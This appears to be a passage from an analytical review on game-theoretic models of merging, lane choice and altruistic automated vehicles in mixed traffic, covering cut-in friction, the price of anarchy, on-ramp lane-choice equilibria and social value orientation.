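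The location of the worst point follows almost directly from the term *m*(1 − *m*), which is largest at 50% whatever the other numbers are. It also depends on the simulation leaving out human drivers cutting in on one another, which Song's derivation includes with a weight of (1 − *m*)². When these cut-ins are restored, friction from cut-ins peaks at about 27% penetration, where it is only 16% higher than with all human drivers, and above about 54% it is lower than with all human drivers. These figures assume the solver's thresholds of 12 and 23 metres, Song's limit of 30 metres for an unforced lane change, and 30 vehicles per kilometre. They leave out ordinary lane changes, which cause much less friction in the model.

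The size of the capacity loss also depends on the simulation's distance thresholds and on how long it assumes a cut-in disturbs traffic. The simulation uses thresholds of 10 and 30 metres instead of the solver's 12 and 23, which raises the share of exploitable clearances from 21% to 36% at 30 vehicles per kilometre. It also assumes that each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds, against 2 seconds for an ordinary lane change. Song reports that the capacity loss shrinks to about 1% if the disturbance lasts 5 seconds and grows to about 9% at 25 seconds. Jin's original model counted only the manoeuvre itself, typically 2 to 4 seconds. A longer time is reasonable because braking outlasts the manoeuvre, but Song does not estimate the 20 seconds from observed cut-ins.

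The thresholds also conflict with the Waymo recordings. A threshold of 23 metres in front of a human driver would rule out any cut-in with less clearance, yet more than half of the recorded cut-ins in front of human drivers had less than 10 metres. The median recorded clearance in front of the Waymo car was about 80% of that in front of a human driver, while Song's threshold for automated vehicles is about half the one for human drivers. The real difference in how drivers treat the two kinds of vehicle is probably much smaller than the model assumes.

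Song also proves that exploitation always reduces capacity. The proof is valid, but it assumes most of its conclusion. It takes as given that drivers accept smaller clearances in front of CAVs, that each such cut-in adds friction, and that friction lowers speed. The model uses the same function *V* for both kinds of vehicle, so it leaves out any benefit from CAVs reacting faster or following more closely. It is useful for showing how small delays could add up, but the 45% figure should not be read as a forecast.

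### Remedies and what they cost

Song proposes that CAVs should drive more assertively where cut-ins are common, by sometimes not letting a driver in and by following at less than 12 metres, which closes the window for cutting in. At 30 metres a second, the free-flow speed in Song's model, 12 metres is a headway of about 0.4 seconds. If the vehicle ahead braked hard, a follower with equally good brakes would have to start braking within that time to avoid hitting it. At 10 metres a second, the same gap gives 1.2 seconds, so the proposal is less dangerous in slow, dense traffic.

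Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners add at least 2 metres of room when there are vehicles in the next lane, so that the automated vehicle can handle closer cut-ins. The extra room protects against collisions, but it also gives human drivers more space to cut in.

Assertive vehicles can also push delay onto others. Reddy and colleagues put their simulator drivers' behaviour into a traffic simulation of the T-junction, with 600 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200 on the side road. At 25% penetration, making automated vehicles with a 1.5-second headway recognisable cut their median delay by 0.8 seconds, because fewer drivers pulled out in front of them, but raised the median delay on the side road from roughly 53 to 93 seconds. At 75% penetration, very cautious vehicles with a 3.5-second headway caused 26% more side-road delay than the recognisable 1.5-second ones, probably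 because the longer headways spread traffic out and left fewer gaps big enough to enter.

A vehicle could also yield less predictably. Alhuraish and colleagues raise this as a question for regulators, provided that it does not compromise collision avoidance. The payoff table shows why a little unpredictability may do more harm than good. If the mainline vehicle refuses one time in ten, the merging driver still does better by merging, but the mainline vehicle's average loss rises from 2 seconds to 2.8, and one merge in ten becomes a conflict. Refusals deter merging drivers only when they happen more than 40% of the time, and drivers then give up gaps it would have been best for them to use. The driver who would save only 1 second by changing lanes gives up once refusals pass 10%.

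The vehicle could therefore yield selectively, making room for drivers whose lane is ending and holding its speed when the other driver could stay in their lane. But it still has to brake at the last moment to avoid a crash. Drivers who learn this will expect it to give way even when it holds its speed, and the late braking leaves a smaller margin if anyone misjudges.

This argument assumes that others can recognise automated vehicles, which may not be true if the vehicles are unmarked. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians may hesitate as long as they cannot tell which cars a computer is driving. The article also mentions Volvo's strategy of not marking its self-driving cars. Vehicles with visible roof sensors are hard to disguise, and Soni and colleagues' participants needed little more than such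 sensors and a sticker to recognise one.

Making automated vehicles indistinguishable from human-driven ones keeps merging drivers from taking advantage of them only while automated vehicles are uncommon. Suppose that human mainline drivers yield 40% of the time, automated vehicles always yield, and merging is worthwhile only if the chance that the next vehicle will yield is at least 60%. When 20% of vehicles are automated, that chance is 52%, so merging drivers wait. When 40% are automated, it is 64%, so they merge in front of every vehicle, including those whose human drivers will not yield, and conflicts occur in 36% of encounters. If the automated vehicles were marked, merging drivers would go only in front of those, and there would be no conflicts. Unmarked automated vehicles could therefore lead drivers to form a merging habit that is dangerous around human drivers.

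The remaining option is to change other road users' incentives. For city streets, Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. The equivalent at a merge would be enforcing priority, so that automated vehicles would still brake cautiously but drivers who relied on that braking to cut in would risk a penalty.

Operators considering more assertive software also have to think about regulators. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. That car was not competing with another driver for a gap, but a car that did not let a merging driver in and then caused a crash would face the same regulators.

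## What selfish lane choice costs the whole road

A mainline driver approaching a busy ramp can move into the next lane early to avoid yielding to merging cars or risking a conflict with them, but this takes up room in a lane that others are using. When hundreds of drivers an hour face this choice, each responds to how crowded the lanes are rather than to a particular opponent, and their choices together determine the crowding.

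### Equilibrium in a stream of traffic

The road researcher John Wardrop set out the matching idea of equilibrium in 1952. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) describes it as a traffic pattern in which no driver can cut their own travel time by changing only their own behaviour. Every lane in use therefore takes the same time, and an unused lane would take at least as long.

In both a Nash and a Wardrop equilibrium, no driver can reduce their own delay by switching lanes alone. In a Nash equilibrium with few drivers, each one takes into account how switching would change the delays. A Wardrop equilibrium assumes that each driver is such a small part of the traffic that one switch doesn't change them.

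Suppose that through vehicles in the lane beside a ramp can stay or move over. Staying delays a vehicle by 6*x* seconds, where *x* is the share of them that stay, because every vehicle that stays makes the merge more crowded. Moving over always delays it by 3 seconds. If fewer than half stay, staying is faster and more drivers do it. If more than half stay, moving over is faster. The equilibrium is therefore *x* = 0.5, where every vehicle loses 3 seconds.

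The average loss is 6*x*² + 3(1 − *x*), which is lowest at *x* = 0.25.

| | Share staying | Loss from staying | Loss from moving over | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrop equilibrium | 50% | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Social optimum | 25% | 1.5 s | 3 s | 2.625 s |

The price of anarchy is 3/2.625, or 8/7, so selfish choice makes the average loss about 14% higher than at the optimum. No driver is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, and a quarter are better off. The optimum is still unstable, because any driver who has moved over could save 1.5 seconds by staying.

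With only four drivers, the Nash and Wardrop equilibria can differ. Each driver who stays then adds 1.5 seconds to the delay of everyone who stays, including their own. If one stays and three move over, a driver who switched to staying would bring the number to two and lose 3 seconds, the same as by moving over. The social optimum is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which two drivers stay. With 100 drivers, the only Nash equilibria have 49 or 50 staying, which is almost exactly the Wardrop result. The small group can remain at its optimum because each driver noticeably affects their own delay, and this effect fades as the group grows.

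### The cost that drivers leave out

A driver who stays beside the ramp loses 6*x* seconds and delays the others who stay by a total of 6*x* seconds. Economists call such a burden on other people an externality. At the equilibrium, a driver who stays instead of moving over saves no time and delays the others by a total of 3 seconds. A toll on staying equivalent to 1.5 seconds would make drivers choose the optimum, because at *x* = 0.25 the time lost by staying plus the toll would equal the time lost by moving over.

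The loss depends on how much delay moving over adds. If it added 1 second, few drivers would stay in the ramp lane and the price of anarchy would be only 1.04. At 6 seconds, everyone would stay although half should move over, and the price of anarchy would be 4/3. At 12 seconds it would be 1 again, because even the optimum would keep everyone in the ramp lane. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that 4/3 is the highest possible value for selfish route choice on any road network where the delay on each link rises linearly with the traffic on that link.

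### The on-ramp lane-choice model

*A Game-Theoretic Model for Aggregate Lane Choice Behavior of Highway Mainline Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Horowitz, 2020) applies this reasoning to a motorway with two mainline lanes and a ramp. Lane 1 is beside the ramp. Only the through vehicles in lane 1 have a choice of lane, because ramp vehicles must merge into lane 1 and vehicles in lane 2 have no reason to leave it.

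Li, Brown and Horowitz (2021), in *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions*, restate the model as the starting point for a study of altruistic vehicles. Let *x* be the share of lane 1's through vehicles that stay, and let *r* be the ramp's share of the neighbouring traffic, meaning the ramp and lane 2 combined. With the unit cost of travel set to 1 in both lanes, the delays are

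- staying: μ(*x* + *r*) + *c*₁*xr*
- moving over: γ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *r*) + *c*₂(1 − *x*)(1 − *r*)

Each formula has a travel cost, which grows with the traffic in the lane, and a merging cost, which is proportional to the product of the two merging streams and so is zero if either is empty. The weight γ raises the cost for drivers who move over. Ramp vehicles have the same delay as vehicles that stay. Vehicles already in lane 2 have the same delay as those that move over, but without the weight γ.

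The model always has exactly one equilibrium. As more drivers move over, the delay from staying falls linearly and the delay from moving over rises linearly, so the two lines cross at most once. If they cross, the crossing is the equilibrium. Otherwise, one option has the shorter delay whatever the other drivers do, and everyone takes it.

In both games, a driver wants to do the opposite of what others do. The two-car payoff table has two pure equilibria because it matters which car gives way. The stream model has one because it depends only on the share of drivers who stay, so any two arrangements with half the drivers staying count as the same equilibrium. The model's merging cost also averages over all the encounters at the gap, including those in which both drivers brake.

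### How large the loss is in the on-ramp model

Li, Brown and Horowitz use the calibrated values μ = 2.4, *c*₁ = 21.3, γ = 8.6 and *c*₂ = 1, and study a ramp with *r* = 0.37. At equilibrium, 54% of the drivers in lane 1 move over. Total delay would be lowest if 60% did, but at equilibrium it is only about 1% above that minimum.

The loss is small because staying in lane and moving over both delay other drivers. At this equilibrium, a driver is delayed by about 5.6 units either way. One more vehicle that stays adds 8.5 units of delay for everyone else, mostly by making merges harder, and one more that moves over adds 6.0. Drivers ignore both of these effects on others, and the two errors largely cancel. In the worked example, moving over harmed nobody, so nothing offset the harm from staying.

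Using the same coefficients for other ramps gives the following results.

| Ramp's share of neighbouring traffic | Move over at equilibrium | Move over at optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 37% | 54% | 60% | 1.01 |
| 60% | 67% | 83% | 1.06 |
| 80% | 75% | 99% | 1.15 |

As the ramp gets busier, each driver who stays in the lane beside it gets in the way of more merging vehicles, and the loss from selfish lane choice grows. Below a ramp share of about 18%, drivers move over slightly too often, so advising them to clear the lane for merging traffic would be wrong, though the loss there is negligible.

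These ratios depend on a total delay that adds lane 1's vehicles, counted as shares of lane 1, to the ramp and lane 2 vehicles, counted as shares of the neighbouring traffic. This sum equals the real total only when the two groups are the same size. The formulas also contain no absolute flows, so doubling the traffic everywhere would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

### Testing lane choice against simulated drivers

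Li's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Potential of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Autonomy Transportation Systems*, compares the on-ramp model's predictions with data from Aimsun, a commercial traffic simulator. *To Stay or to Bypass* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) describes the fitting method more clearly and adapts the model to weaving sections by adding vehicles that leave lane 2, cross lane 1 and take the off-ramp. These vehicles slow drivers who stay in lane 1 by cutting across it, and make it harder to move into lane 2 because they are coming out of it.

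He and colleagues simulated the traffic in SUMO, an open-source simulator. They assigned 800 through vehicles an hour to lane 1 and divided another 600 an hour among the entering vehicles, the exiting vehicles and the through traffic in lane 2. Each of the 415 runs covered 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, because the shares took more than 5,000 seconds to settle. They then chose the cost weights that satisfied the equilibrium conditions in as many runs as possible. On 320 new runs, the predicted share of drivers staying was off by 1% to 1.6% on average.

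They also applied the same weights to altered traffic. Making the simulated drivers more aggressive hardly changed the errors. Lowering the exiting vehicles' speed limit from 20 to 13.9 metres a second raised the average error to as much as 11%. When He and colleagues refitted the model to that traffic, the weight on conflicts with exiting vehicles in lane 2 rose from 3.1 to 8.3. An engineer would therefore have to recalibrate the model wherever speeds differ.

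A good fit to SUMO shows that a few linear cost functions can reproduce the behaviour of simulated drivers, but not that real drivers would settle into the same shares. He and colleagues name tests on real traffic as a priority. The model may overstate how many real drivers change lanes. Its on-ramp coefficients imply that more than half of the drivers move over at a moderately busy ramp, while Holley and colleagues found that only 3.3% of mainline vehicles that had spent time near a merging vehicle changed lanes. Drivers who moved over earlier, before they were near any merging vehicle, may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

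Both models also apply only to free-moving traffic, as He and colleagues say of theirs, and cannot represent a queue or the capacity drop. If selfish lane choice causes a flowing merge to jam, any ratio computed from these formulas would greatly understate the harm.

### Driving as competition for space and time

Lane-choice models leave out the details of how vehicles move around each other. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) study the trajectory game, which includes those details, and look for a limit on how bad any of its equilibria can be.

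Each driver's cost has a personal part and a joint part. The personal part depends only on the driver's own path and includes, for example, travel time and harsh acceleration. The joint part depends on how close the vehicles come to each other.

Zanardi and colleagues turn the joint part into a congestion game, in which players choose from a set of resources and the penalty for using each resource grows as more players use it. Each resource is a small square of road at a particular moment. A vehicle's path uses the squares it covers at each moment, so two paths that cross at different times use different resources.

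The game includes several copies of the grid because counting only the squares a vehicle covers would register collisions but not near misses. A vehicle takes up roughly its own area on the first copy and a wider circle on each further copy. In one illustration the circles have radii of 1.5, 3.5 and 6 metres. Two cars that pass a few metres apart overlap only on the outer copies, where the cost is low, and the cost rises as they come closer.

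### The theoretical limit

The limit follows from a short argument. At an equilibrium, no driver would gain by switching alone to the path they would take at the social optimum. Adding this up over all the drivers shows that the total equilibrium cost, *C*(eq), is no more than the sum of what each would pay after switching alone. For congestion games, that sum is at most λ*C*(opt) + μ*C*(eq), where *C*(opt) is the lowest possible total and λ and μ are constants (μ here is unrelated to the lane weight above). Rearranging gives

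price of anarchy ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

If the cost of a square rises in proportion to the number of vehicles using it, the constants are 5/3 and 1/3, and the limit is 2.5. If the cost rises quadratically, the limit is about 9.6, and if it rises cubically, about 41.5. Drivers who are very sensitive to how many cars surround them could in theory end up in very bad equilibria. Zanardi and colleagues expect this sensitivity to be low in practice, and common driving models assume that cost is proportional to the number of vehicles.

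Personal costs tighten the limit. Let α be the largest number for which every driver's personal cost is at least α times their joint cost, at every equilibrium and every optimum. In the proportional case, the limit becomes

(5 + 3α)/(2 + 3α).

The limit is 2.5 when α = 0 and only closeness to others matters. It falls to 1.6 at α = 1 and about 1.09 at α = 10. When α is large, drivers care mostly about their own time and comfort, and their choices barely affect one another, so selfish choices can do little harm.

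This result assumes that each driver fixes a whole path at the start, whereas real drivers react. It also gives an upper bound, not an estimate, because it must hold for the worst equilibrium of every game of this type.

### The measured loss

To see how much is lost when vehicles can react, Zanardi and colleagues trained driving software in simulated merges and intersections with two to four vehicles. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards good results. Vehicles could keep their lane, slow down, or change lanes to either side. In some training runs, one program controlled all the vehicles and tried to minimise their total cost, to estimate the social optimum. In the others, each vehicle learned separately to minimise its own cost, to estimate an equilibrium.

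In separate runs, the vehicles learned to go through in different orders, which Zanardi and colleagues call different driving cultures. The researchers divided the cost of the worst culture by the lowest cost they had found.

| Vehicles | Merge | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

Zanardi and colleagues consider these losses small and call the gain from central control marginal. That is fair compared with a theoretical limit of 2.5 or more, but a 41% higher cost is not marginal for the people in the two cars. The figures could also be too low or too high. Five to ten training runs per scenario cannot reveal every equilibrium, so a worse one may exist. If some vehicles had not finished learning, part of the measured inefficiency would come from poor training rather than selfishness.

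### Why the estimates differ

The on-ramp studies present selfish lane choice as a cause of inefficiency, although their own example implies a loss of about 1%. Zanardi and colleagues measured much larger losses, from 16% to 41%, yet concluded that selfish driving is efficient.

The price of anarchy depends on what a model counts as cost. If every driver in the worked example also had 60 seconds of unavoidable travel time, the average would be 63 seconds at the equilibrium and 62.625 at the optimum. The price of anarchy would fall from 1.14 to 1.006, although drivers would lose as much time as before. The payoff table for two cars counts only the seconds lost at the merge, which is partly why its price of anarchy is as high as 2. Zanardi and colleagues include closeness to other cars and discomfort as well as time. Ratios from models that add up different things can't be ranked against each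 other, and seconds lost per vehicle would be a better basis for comparison.

The models also describe two kinds of loss. In the on-ramp model, the only equilibrium falls short of the optimum because each driver ignores the harm to others. In the trajectory games, some equilibria are close to the optimum, and the loss comes from vehicles settling on a worse order. The two-car table shows the second kind of loss, since its better equilibrium is also its social optimum. A priority rule can move drivers from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it can't remove the externality in the on-ramp model, which calls for a toll or for vehicles that take others' delay into account.

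Neither approach includes the vehicles queuing behind. The trajectory games model at most four cars, so a merging order that suits those four can still hold up a long line. Both sets of estimates are probably too low in traffic dense enough that one driver's hesitation slows one car after another behind.

### Two classes of vehicle and two kinds of equilibrium

In mixed autonomy traffic, it can also matter which vehicles travel together. *Equilibrium Modeling of Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow Based on Game Theory* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2022) models human drivers as one player and automated vehicles as the other, with the two classes competing for the width of the road.

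*Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2024) summarises the game. Each class bids for a share of the road between 0 and 1. If the bids add up to 1 or less, each class drives in its own part of the road, at a speed that depends on how crowded that part is. If they add up to more than 1, the classes mix and travel at one common speed.

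Mixing is always an equilibrium. If one class bids for the whole road, the bids total more than 1 whatever the other class bids, so the other class can't gain by changing its bid. Separation can also be an equilibrium. Each class has a minimum share of the road on which it could travel alone at the mixed speed. If the two minimums add up to less than 1, the remaining share is what Chen and colleagues call the cooperation surplus. Dividing it makes at least one class faster without slowing the other, so separation is Pareto efficient and mixing is not. If the minimums add up to more than 1, mixing is the only equilibrium and is efficient.

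An invented example shows where the surplus comes from. Half the vehicles are automated, and there is one vehicle for every 30 metres of lane. Each vehicle takes up 9 metres for its length and standstill gap, plus the distance it covers during its headway, which is measured here from the rear of the vehicle ahead. An automated vehicle follows another automated vehicle with a headway of 1 second, and all other vehicles follow with a headway of 2 seconds.

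- **Mixed.** In random order, a quarter of the vehicles are automated ones following their own kind, so the average headway is 1.75 seconds. The speed *u* satisfies 9 + 1.75*u* = 30, which gives 12 metres a second.
- **Minimum shares.** At 12 metres a second, the automated vehicles need 35% of the road to themselves and the human drivers need 55%. The surplus is 10%.
- **Separated.** If the classes split the surplus evenly, the automated vehicles have 40% of the road and travel at 15 metres a second. The human drivers have 60% and travel at 13.5. On a five-lane road, that is two lanes and three.

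The whole gain comes from automated vehicles following one another more often. If they kept a 1-second headway behind any vehicle, the minimum shares would add up to 1 and there would be no gain from separation.

The model's weakness is that it treats each class of vehicles as a single decision-maker, when individual drivers choose their own lanes. In the example, a human driver could move into the automated lanes and travel at 15 metres a second instead of 13.5, and if enough drivers did this, the traffic would mix again. Drivers have no reason to switch only if the surplus is divided so that both classes travel at the same speed, 14 metres a second. Separation therefore needs either that division or a rule about who may use which lane.

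Li, Chen and Zhang propose a speed policy that guarantees an efficient equilibrium at all traffic densities. They also find that a lane policy can have counterintuitive effects even when all players are rational. Earlier models simply assumed which equilibrium would arise. Logghe and Immers (2008), for example, assumed that trucks keep to as few lanes as they can without losing speed.

### Looking for cooperation between cars and trucks

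Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of separation in real traffic. Their vehicles were human-driven cars and trucks, so the study tests the idea but provides no direct evidence about automated vehicles. They use "cooperation" to mean a traffic pattern that benefits both cars and trucks, whether or not drivers communicate or intend it.

They used the three middle lanes of the Interstate 80 recordings from which Arbis and Dixit took their merges. For cars and trucks separately, they estimated how speed depends on spacing and on the type of vehicle ahead. At the same speed, cars left about 2.2 times as much room behind a truck as behind another car. At half-second intervals in the recordings, they calculated the speed expected if cars and trucks were fully mixed and compared it with the average speed of each class. They counted a moment as cooperative if neither class was slower than the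 mixed speed and at least one was faster.

There was a surplus in 13.83% of cases, more often when traffic was lighter and when drivers changed lanes more. The average surplus in those cases was 15% of the road's width, which Chen and colleagues convert to 330 extra vehicles an hour per lane. Cars received about 81% of the surplus, but there were 1,401 cars and only 39 trucks. Relative to the room each class needs, trucks gained nearly six times as much as cars.

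The 13.83% figure is weak evidence of cooperation. The estimated speed formulas were off by 2.5 to 7.8 mph on average, so some moments would pass the test by chance. If each class were equally likely to be above or below the predicted mixed speed, independently of the other, both would be above it 25% of the time.

The 15% saving is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Separating cars from trucks saves room only because fewer cars follow trucks, and each car that no longer does saves about 1.2 times the normal spacing. Trucks made up 2% to 3% of the vehicles, so only about that share of cars would be following one in fully mixed traffic. The saving should be about 3% of the road at most, before subtracting any extra room that trucks need behind other trucks. The estimate of that extra room comes from three pairs of trucks.

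Automated vehicles could gain more than these trucks did, but only once they are common. With the headways in the invented example, full separation cuts the average headway from 1.75 seconds to 1.5 when half the vehicles are automated, but only from 1.99 to 1.9 when a tenth are. One vehicle in ten is also too few to fill a lane of a three-lane road.

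## Vehicles that give weight to other people's delay

Selfish lane choice wastes time because each driver doesn't account for the delay they cause others. Designers can include that delay in an automated vehicle's objective. The vehicle still decides alone, and how much it helps depends on how nearby human drivers respond.

### Altruism weight and social value orientation

An altruism weight, *w*, describes how much a driver cares about someone else's loss. The driver minimises

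own loss + *w* × the other driver's loss.

A driver with *w* = 0 is selfish, and one with *w* = 1 cares as much about a second lost by the other driver as about a second of their own. A driver with a negative weight prefers that the other driver lose time.

Psychologists describe the same preference as an angle, called social value orientation. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on software for on-ramp merging, traces it to Griesinger and colleagues, who drew a preference as a direction on a ring, with a person's own reward along one axis and the other person's along the other. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought the idea into automated driving. If *r*₁ is the driver's own reward, *r*₂ the other driver's and φ the angle, the driver maximises

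*g* = *r*₁ cos φ + *r*₂ sin φ.

Dividing by cos φ gives *w* = tan φ. An egoistic driver has an angle of 0. A prosocial driver, at 45 degrees, maximises the joint reward, and an altruistic driver, at 90 degrees, ignores their own reward. A competitive driver, at −45 degrees, maximises how much their reward exceeds the other driver's. In the laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about 40% of people are egoistic and about 50% prosocial. Because people vary so much, *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes relying on automated vehicles, rather than human drivers, to be considerate at a merge.

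Schwarting and colleagues mainly used the angle to predict what human drivers would do. For each candidate angle, their program computes the path a driver with that angle would take in a Nash equilibrium, and it favours the angles whose paths best match the driver's movements so far. They tested it on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that treated the other car as a moving obstacle, the squared error in predicted positions was 5% lower with a game between egoistic drivers, 18% lower with a game that used the best fixed angle for each encounter, and 25% lower with a game that kept re-estimating the angle.

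Any extra number that adjusts to a driver's latest movements is likely to improve predictions, so the improvement does not prove that the angle measures character. In the paper's main example, the mainline driver is egoistic after two seconds, becomes more prosocial by the fifth second as the car drops back, and is egoistic again once the other car has merged, which is too fast a change for a stable trait. Merging drivers also came out as more competitive than mainline drivers, which may partly reflect the end of the lane getting closer. In a simulated merge, the estimate was poor until the two cars began to affect each other, so a vehicle may not have a good estimate of the other driver's angle until the negotiation has started.

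### Altruism in the payoff table

Suppose the mainline vehicle in the payoff table signals its choice before the merging driver acts, for example by easing off early. If it yields, it loses 2 seconds and the merging driver loses nothing. If it keeps its speed, the merging driver waits and loses 4 seconds. A vehicle with altruism weight *w* counts these losses as 2 and 4*w*, so it yields when *w* is above one half, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. It can therefore produce the social optimum even if it values the other driver's time only slightly more than half as much as its own.

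Too much altruism can waste time. When the merging driver leads, going delays the mainline driver by 2 seconds, and waiting delays the merging driver by 4. A merging driver who gives the other's delay a weight above 2, or about 63 degrees, would wait, doubling the total delay from 2 seconds to 4. A leader with a weight of exactly 1 avoids both too little and too much altruism, because it minimizes the total delay.

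If both drivers choose at the same time, altruism does not determine who goes first. Suppose the merging driver waits and the mainline vehicle keeps its speed. The merging driver loses 4 seconds whatever the mainline vehicle does, so at any altruism weight, yielding would only delay the mainline vehicle by 2 seconds and help nobody. The merging driver has no reason to go either, since both would then lose 10 seconds. This outcome is an equilibrium at every weight, and so is "merge and yield". Two drivers who both want the lowest total loss can therefore lose 4 seconds in total instead of 2, or 10 each if the merging driver goes and the mainline vehicle keeps its speed.

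Altruism makes the mainline vehicle more willing to yield when it is unsure what the merging driver will do. A selfish vehicle yields if it estimates more than a 20% chance that the merging driver will go. A vehicle that gives the other driver's delay a weight of 1 counts a conflict as 20 seconds instead of 10, so it yields if it estimates more than a 10% chance. But a merging driver who doesn't know this will still wait.

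The table also leaves out the vehicles behind. If two cars following the mainline vehicle each lost 2 seconds as well, yielding would add 6 seconds of delay to save 4. A vehicle that considers only the driver alongside could then cause more total delay than a selfish one. To weigh everyone's delay, it would have to estimate the queues on both the mainline and the ramp.

### An early test with people

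Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, had people drive alongside an automated car with an adjustable altruism weight. They recruited 21 people and kept the 19 with driving licences. On a simulated two-lane road, the two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes before the road ended, after 100 or 200 metres. Participants watched from above and drove with a keyboard. The researchers did not tell them that software was driving the other car.

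The automated car planned six seconds ahead for both cars, choosing the joint plan with the highest value of α × (its own reward) + (1 − α) × (the person's reward). It carried out the first step of its own part of that plan, then planned again. Bansal and colleagues call α the selfishness factor, and it corresponds to an altruism weight of (1 − α)/α. They recorded 325 trials across six values of α, and counted a failure when a car did not reach its lane in time.

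| Selfishness factor | Altruism weight | Person failed | Automated car failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the person counts | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

People merged fastest when the factor was 0.6, significantly faster than against the selfish car, and the automated car did at least as well at 0.4 and 0.6 as at 1. The fully unselfish car did worst because it placed no value on reaching its own lane. It often steered back and forth after the person had finished merging, and participants rated it the least considerate. Among the other five settings, they rated the car less considerate as its selfishness rose. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) similarly reports that, for learned driving, the best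 angle lies between pure egoism and pure altruism.

The evidence for a moderate setting is weak. Each setting had about 54 trials, so a failure rate of 2.1% represents one failed trial and 6.7% represents three or four. The selfish car also had a disadvantage unrelated to its selfishness, because it planned as though the person would help it reach its goal. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this false assumption explains why it did worse than the fairer cars even for itself. Each car also needed the lane that the other was leaving, so helping the other driver cleared its own path, a benefit that a mainline vehicle doesn't get when it yields at an ordinary ramp.

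### Altruistic vehicles beside a ramp

When many vehicles are choosing lanes, each one's altruism changes the choices of drivers it never meets. Li and colleagues study this by adding altruistic vehicles to their on-ramp model, in which through vehicles either stay in the lane beside the ramp or move over. An altruistic vehicle minimises its own delay plus β times the delay it adds for everyone else in the stream, where the altruism weight β is between 0 and 1.

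Let Φ be the share of through vehicles that moves over when all of them are selfish, and Δ the share that gives the lowest total delay. For ramps where Φ is smaller than Δ, Li and colleagues prove that altruistic vehicles reduce total delay if and only if β is above zero and their share of the through vehicles exceeds Φ. Total delay reaches its minimum if and only if β is 1 and the altruistic share is at least Δ. At their example ramp, Φ is 54% and Δ is 60%, so more than 54% of through vehicles must be altruistic before total delay falls, and it can fall by at most about 1%.

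The vehicles don't need to be fully altruistic to achieve most of what is possible. When there are plenty of them, the share moving over settles at

(1 − β)/(1 + β) × Φ + 2β/(1 + β) × Δ.

With β = 0.5, this is two thirds of the way from Φ to Δ. The avoidable delay grows with the square of the distance from Δ, so it is a ninth of what it is at Φ.

A vehicle can measure its own delay fairly easily, but it has to estimate the delay it causes others. Li and colleagues assume that every altruistic vehicle misjudges this delay by the same factor, which lies between known limits *e*ₗ and *e*ᵤ, and look for the weight β with the best worst case. For ramps like their example, this weight is 1/√(*e*ₗ*e*ᵤ). If the estimates could range from accurate to four times the true delay, it is 0.5.

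An overestimate makes too many vehicles move over, but however large the error, the share that does so cannot exceed 2Δ − Φ, which is as far above the optimum as Φ is below it. In this model, altruistic vehicles may therefore fail to reduce total delay, but they never raise it above its level when everyone is selfish.

### Why the first altruistic vehicles may change nothing

The stay-or-move-over example shows where the threshold comes from. Staying beside the ramp delays a driver by 6*x* seconds, where *x* is the share of vehicles that stay, and moving over delays a driver by 3 seconds, so selfish drivers split evenly. Suppose that 20% of the vehicles are automated and always move over. The ramp lane would be less crowded, so some human drivers who would have moved over stay instead, until half of all vehicles are staying again and the two delays are equal. Human drivers can offset the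 automated vehicles in this way until 50% of vehicles are automated, when every human driver is staying. Above that share, staying is faster than moving over.

| Automated share | Share of all vehicles staying | Human drivers' average loss | Automated vehicles' average loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3 s | – | 3 s |
| 25% | 50% | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| 50% | 50% | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
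| 60% | 40% | 2.4 s | 3 s | 2.76 s |
| 75% | 25% | 1.5 s | 3 s | 2.625 s |
| 90% | 25% | 1.5 s | 2.75 s | 2.625 s |

Average delay is lowest when 75% of vehicles are automated. Above that share, some automated vehicles should stay in the ramp lane, which would otherwise be too empty. Between 50% and 75%, human drivers get the whole benefit.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a weaving section, which they model as a Stackelberg game. One controller directs all the automated vehicles and moves first, choosing how many of them stay so as to minimise total delay given how human drivers will respond. The human drivers then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium. The penetration rate here covers only the through vehicles in the lane beside the ramp.

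In the cases that Wang and colleagues analyse, the roles in the example are reversed. Selfish drivers move over too often, so the automated vehicles stay and human drivers respond by moving over. Delay is constant until the automated share reaches the share of vehicles that would stay if all were selfish. It then falls until the automated share reaches the share that should stay at the social optimum, and is constant after that. In their numerical illustration, delay starts to fall at an automated share of about 60% and reaches its minimum at about 70%. The illustration has only a few hundred vehicles an hour, so few that they would seldom get in each other's way.

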